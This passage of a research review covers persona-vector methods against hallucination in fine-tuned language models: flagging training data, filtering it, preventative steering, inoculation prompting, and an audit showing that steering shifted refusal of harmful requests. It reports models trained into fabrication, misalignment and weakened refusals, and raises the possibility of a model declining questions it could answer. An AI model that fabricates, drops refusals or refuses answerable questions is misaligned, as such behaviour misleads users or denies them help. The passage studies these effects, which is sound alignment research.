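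The finding may simply reflect how the vector was made. One of the extraction prompts asked for made-up details wherever a question was ambiguous, so such answers may score high on the vector because of that prompt. This would not make the flags wrong, since the high-scoring samples did increase hallucination as a group. But Anthropic does not report training a model only on answers to underspecified queries, which would show how much those answers contribute to the increase.

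### Detecting false data without predicting its effect

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether persona vectors could flag training data that changes a single fact. In one example, the training answers claim that Remain won Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership. The researchers generated one set of answers with a model instructed to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false, and another with a model given a coherent account of a world in which the claim was true. They removed the instructions and the account before fine-tuning.

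Before training, both sets of answers scored higher on hallucination than matching answers based on the true fact, and this gap was larger than the gap for any of the other seven traits. So the vector detected the falsehood, but it gave both sets similar scores even though the instructed answers caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

This shows that a high hallucination score can't serve as a general measure of how dangerous a dataset is. It leaves open whether the score predicts fabrication, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not measure how much the trained models fabricated. Both datasets might have increased fabrication equally, in which case similar scores would have been correct. The comparison also differed from projection difference, since it subtracted the projection of true answers instead of the model's own answers.

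The choice of baseline affected another of their results. When they projected the math, trivia, cooking and sports data without subtracting a baseline, dishonesty scores within each subject rose as the answers became more wrong. But each subject started from a different level, so the scores had almost no correlation with misalignment across subjects (0.05), and no single cutoff would have worked for all four. Subtracting the model's own answers to the same questions might remove much of this difference.

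### Whether removing flagged data is enough

Finding the samples that most strongly encourage a behavior doesn't guarantee that removing them will prevent it. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 samples and tried to remove seven behaviors, such as using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored the samples with several methods, including a probe built similarly to a persona vector. Removing the top-scoring 10% was generally no better than removing 10% at random. Refusal of harmful requests was the main exception.

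The same methods worked much better when the cause was concentrated in one part of the data. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 samples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and a model trained on the mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the half that the probe ranked highest reduced this rate to 2.7%, compared with 13.9% for a random half. A judge model that read the text reduced it to zero, but risky financial advice is easier to recognize than an answer that fills in a missing detail without saying so.

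Rosser and Lee suspect that filtering fails when fine-tuning draws out a behavior the model already has, because almost any data can do that. Hallucination could be such a behavior, since Qwen's score is well above zero before any fine-tuning. The LMSYS-Chat-1M test doesn't show whether filtering would fail for hallucination, because the researchers trained on the extremes of the ranking. Someone preparing a dataset would instead remove the flagged samples and train on all the rest.

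## Adding the vector during training to prevent fabrication

If removing flagged data isn't enough, or the data contain something the model needs to learn, a developer can keep all the data and use preventative steering instead. This method adds the hallucination vector to the residual stream throughout fine-tuning and removes it when training ends.

Adding the vector during training is meant to prevent fabrication, even though the vector makes a model fabricate more while it is present. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine. The vector already supplies the shift toward fabrication that would help the model fit the data, so training tends to build less of that shift into the weights.

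### A one-number example

Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number described how inclined a model is to fabricate. The number starts at 1, but the model would fit the training data best at 4, so ordinary fine-tuning raises the number by 3.

Suppose a model starts at 1 along the hallucination vector and its training data would push it up to 4. If a researcher adds 3 during training, the model is already at 4, so the data no longer pushes it up and the weights stay as they were. The model returns to 1 when the researcher removes the vector. If the researcher adds 5 instead, the model starts at 6 and training pushes it down to 4, which leaves it at −1 once the vector is removed.

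| Amount added | Position at the start of training | Push from the data | Position after training, vector removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | +3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | −2 | −1 |

Subtracting 3 after ordinary training would also bring this model back to 1. In a real model, though, inference-time steering can make good answers worse, while a model trained with preventative steering is not steered when it answers.

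### What happens to the training signal

Grant and colleagues measured whether training pushes activations along the persona vector or against it in real models. For each activation, they calculated the negative gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change would make the training text more probable. They then took the cosine similarity between this direction and the persona vector. Training amplifies the trait when the value is positive and weakens it when the value is negative.

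The main case was the evil vector in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On evil training data, steering with a coefficient of 2 reversed the push, changing the cosine from 0.0122 to −0.0214. A random vector of the same length did not reverse it. The reversed push shrank almost to zero during training, as it would in the one-number example once the model settled. With the vector removed, the trained model's activations were less far along the evil direction than the original model's, as in the last row of the table.

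Larger coefficients gave better protection even after they exceeded what was needed to fit the training data. If the vector supplied only what was needed, it should lower the loss on those data. It lowered the loss at coefficients up to 1, most of all at 0.75, but higher coefficients raised the loss above its unsteered level. The evil score after training still kept falling, from 91.7 without steering to 63.3 at a coefficient of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9.

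The loss and the push are mathematically linked. Since the method adds $\alpha v$ to the activation $h_t$ at every token $t$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\alpha} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} L^\top v$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the total push along the vector. It is zero where the loss is lowest, which is at an added amount of 3 in the one-number example. Adding more than that raises the loss, and training then pushes against the vector.

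This explanation is incomplete. In one experiment, Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the gradient that lay along the evil vector, at every layer and without any steering. By the logic of the one-number example, the model should then have stayed where it was. But the evil score still reached 89.6, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training of the same length, so the model must have acquired the trait through other directions. When they deleted the same part of the gradient during preventative steering, the score was 43.2, up from 23.6 with steering alone. Most of the protection survived, so it can't have come only from the push along the vector.

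The gap is widest for hallucination, the only one of the seven traits Grant and colleagues tested in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that preventative steering failed to control. Training that model on hallucination data pushed activations along the hallucination vector, and a steering coefficient of about 1.14 was enough to reverse the push. Even at a coefficient of 9, training still raised the hallucination score from 20.4 to 86.0, compared with 99.3 without steering. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the push was already attenuating without steering, and preventative steering lowered the score only from 99.2 to 98.5.

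### Teaching a model new facts

Preventative steering did much better in an experiment that Chen and Arditi, two of the persona-vector researchers, published in September 2025. They tested whether learning true facts makes a model more likely to fabricate, and whether the vector could prevent this.

Chen and Arditi used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to generate 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, which was later than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training cutoff. Claude rephrased each fact as 20 question-and-answer conversations, and they fine-tuned Qwen on these conversations. They then tested it with a new phrasing of each question. Some of the facts may be wrong because a language model generated them, but this hardly affects the experiment, since Qwen had little basis for stating them whether they were true or false.

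Before training, Qwen answered about 6% of the questions correctly, because it could infer some later events from earlier ones. After training it answered 93% correctly, but it also fabricated more on the standard hallucination questions. Chen and Arditi then looked for the steering coefficient that would bring the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20:

| Method | Coefficient needed | Accuracy on the new facts |
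| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | none (hallucination stays raised) | 93% |
| Inference-time steering | 2.0 | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |

Preventative steering kept 73 of the 87 points that Qwen gained from training, while inference-time steering kept 31. Inference-time steering also substantially lowered MMLU accuracy, whereas preventative steering left it intact at every coefficient tested.

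The heavy loss of new facts under inference-time steering makes sense if the vector represents a tendency to state things without grounds. Qwen may store a new fact less strongly than one it saw many times in its original training, so subtracting the vector could suppress new facts along with fabrications. The 14 points missing under preventative steering could be facts that Qwen learned to state only while the vector was present. Adding the vector back during the test would show whether those facts are still in the weights.

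### Invention or forgetting

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists controlled studies in which fine-tuning on unknown facts increased hallucination in short answers, long-form text and instruction data. The effect is well supported, but its cause is disputed. Chen and Arditi attribute it to broad learning, in which the model learns a general tendency to make ungrounded statements.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute these hallucinations to forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other facts it could recall before fine-tuning peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. There was no such fall when they trained it only on facts it could already recall.

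To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of made-up places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others with random identifiers. After the model was trained on a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points. With random identifiers, it never dropped by more than 4 points. A general habit of answering without grounds should have lowered accuracy equally in both cases, so they conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things.

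Kaplan and colleagues' result is strong evidence about forgetting but weaker evidence about invention, because they count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to answer that question correctly. Their test would miss a model that had become more prone to invent answers but still answered those questions correctly. Chen and Arditi's questions invite invention, so they can detect this change. Forgetting and increased invention may well both occur. Putting the invention questions to a model trained on random identifiers would help separate them, since we would expect a higher hallucination score from broad learning but not from interference.

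Kaplan and colleagues also used a different remedy, self-distillation, which penalizes the model during training when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the 15-point fall to about 2 points and lowered accuracy on the new facts by less than 1.5 points. The loss in Chen and Arditi's experiment was larger, at 14 points, but the two remedies have not been compared on the same test. Self-distillation might preserve old facts without making the model any less likely to fabricate.

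### Training on clean data

Developers won't always know whether a dataset encourages fabrication, so they may use preventative steering on harmless data. Chen and Arditi tested this on the two medical datasets that had not made Qwen more prone to hallucinate, one of correct answers and one of Qwen's own answers. Steering lowered the hallucination score from its baseline to about zero and hardly changed MMLU accuracy.

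The one-number example predicts this. If the data fit best at 1, where the model already is, adding 3 during training causes the model to shift by −3 to compensate, which leaves it at −2 once the vector is removed. Preventative steering on clean data can therefore reduce a tendency the model already had.

The model could have reached a score near zero by declining questions that it was able to answer, and a multiple-choice test like MMLU would be poor at detecting this. The reduction also does not occur in every setting. Grant and colleagues took models that had already acquired a trait and trained them further on the same data with preventative steering, which lowered every trait they tested except hallucination.

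### A safety audit

Tang and colleagues tested what else preventative steering changes. They repeated the fine-tuning of their three models on hallucination data with steering coefficients from 0 to 3, in steps of 0.25, and ran HarmBench each time.

| Model | HarmBench success at 0 | HarmBench success at 3 | Hallucination score at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
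| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The vector was meant to reduce hallucination, but it changed refusal much more. Most of that change came at coefficients up to 1.25, where all three models still scored above 96 on hallucination. MMLU and coherence stayed nearly constant, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed that the models' handling of harmful requests had changed.

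The change was an improvement here, but the hallucination data had probably weakened the models' refusals, and preventative steering may mostly have limited that damage. Steering may not make an undamaged model safer.

Scores on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful requests, fell along with those on HarmBench. But on the unsafe requests in XSTest, compliance leveled off at roughly 25–30% in the smaller Qwen model and 37–43% in the larger one, even as scores on the other two tests approached zero. Llama's HarmBench success rate reached its minimum of 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 and then rose, though the rise could be noise because each point is a single training run. The drops of 39 to 85 points in HarmBench success are much less likely to be noise, because they appeared in all three models.

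### Why the two experiments disagree

Chen and Arditi returned hallucination to its baseline with a coefficient of 1.25. Tang and colleagues used the same coefficient on the same Qwen model and saw almost no reduction. The obvious differences are that Chen and Arditi steered every layer and trained on new facts, while Tang and colleagues steered one layer and trained on answers that openly displayed the trait.

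Either difference could be responsible. Training on data with fabrication in every answer should push the model toward fabricating more strongly than training on plain statements of fact. Also, when only one layer is steered, later layers can still learn to fabricate from the altered residual stream.

It is less likely that the coefficient was too small. Grant and colleagues also steered one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while training on hallucination data, and still saw little protection at a coefficient of 9, although the push along the vector had reversed well below that value. What the model learned apparently did not depend much on that direction at that layer. Steering every layer while training on the hallucination data would show whether the number of layers or the kind of data matters more.

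So far, the favorable result applies only to data that raise fabrication as a side effect. This is probably the more common case, since few developers would knowingly train on thousands of invented answers.

### A possible link with refusal

The hallucination vector may partly represent a tendency to answer instead of declining, because half of the extraction prompts told the model to acknowledge ignorance. The vector could therefore also affect refusals of harmful requests.

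Under this hypothesis, the vector supplies the tendency to answer during training, so the model learns less of that tendency and keeps more of its refusals. The sycophancy vector should matter less, because flattering and frank responses both answer the question. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that steering with the sycophancy vector changed HarmBench success by no more than about 6 points in any model.

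But if one tendency governed both behaviors, the steered models should also have admitted ignorance more often. Instead, their hallucination scores hardly changed during most of the shift in refusal. The overlap may be only partial, or the scores may have been so close to the maximum that a moderate change in the tendency made no visible difference.

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that reducing hallucination can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. When they steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from a hallucination direction while it answered, its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but the success rate of harmful requests on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. They also found that some of the same attention heads contribute to both hallucination and refusal.

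This supports a connection between hallucination and refusal, though less hallucination went with weaker refusal instead of stronger. The difference may come from how they built their direction. They trained on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, so the opposite of the direction is giving a correct answer, not admitting ignorance. Steering toward correct answers could easily make a model more willing to answer everything, including harmful requests.

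Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by subtracting the persona vector from an original model, without fine-tuning, and counting how often it refuses. They could also test models trained with the vector on the harmless requests in XSTest, which check for needless refusals. Tang and colleagues reported results only for the unsafe requests. If the vector represents answering as opposed to declining, models trained with it should refuse more of the harmless requests too.

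### Using a prompt instead of a vector

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea without adding a vector to the activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) modify every training example to include an instruction that elicits the unwanted trait, then omit the instruction when the model is in use. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English and still often used capitals.

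Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model's behavior in general. This explanation fits Grant and colleagues' measurements for evil better than it fits preventative steering, because the prompts lowered the loss on the training data, whereas the vector raised it at the coefficients that protected best.

For hallucination, prompts also worked better than the vector. Grant and colleagues used two of the fabricating instructions from the extraction procedure. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a hallucination score of 60.7 with the prompts and 86.0 with the vector, and Qwen3-4B had scores of 56.3 and 98.5. An instruction can account for the role, the confident tone and the invented details at once, which may be more than a single direction at one layer can do.

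However, the prompts interfered more with harmless learning than the vector did. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the hallucination data in capital letters, a model trained with neither the vector nor the prompts wrote 99% of its letters as capitals. The figure was 65% with the vector and 40% with the prompts. But the vector did very little to prevent fabrication. The model trained with it still scored 96.0 on hallucination, compared with 61.5 for the model trained with the prompts.

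Inoculation prompting is also easier to use because it doesn't require access to activations. Tan and colleagues applied it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't provide that access. But a prompt can still bring out the trait later. Their models trained on insecure code behaved well under ordinary conditions, but some gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the system prompt said that they write insecure code. A developer who inoculates a model against fabrication should therefore also test it with prompts that ask for confident, detailed answers, since these resemble the instructions used in training.
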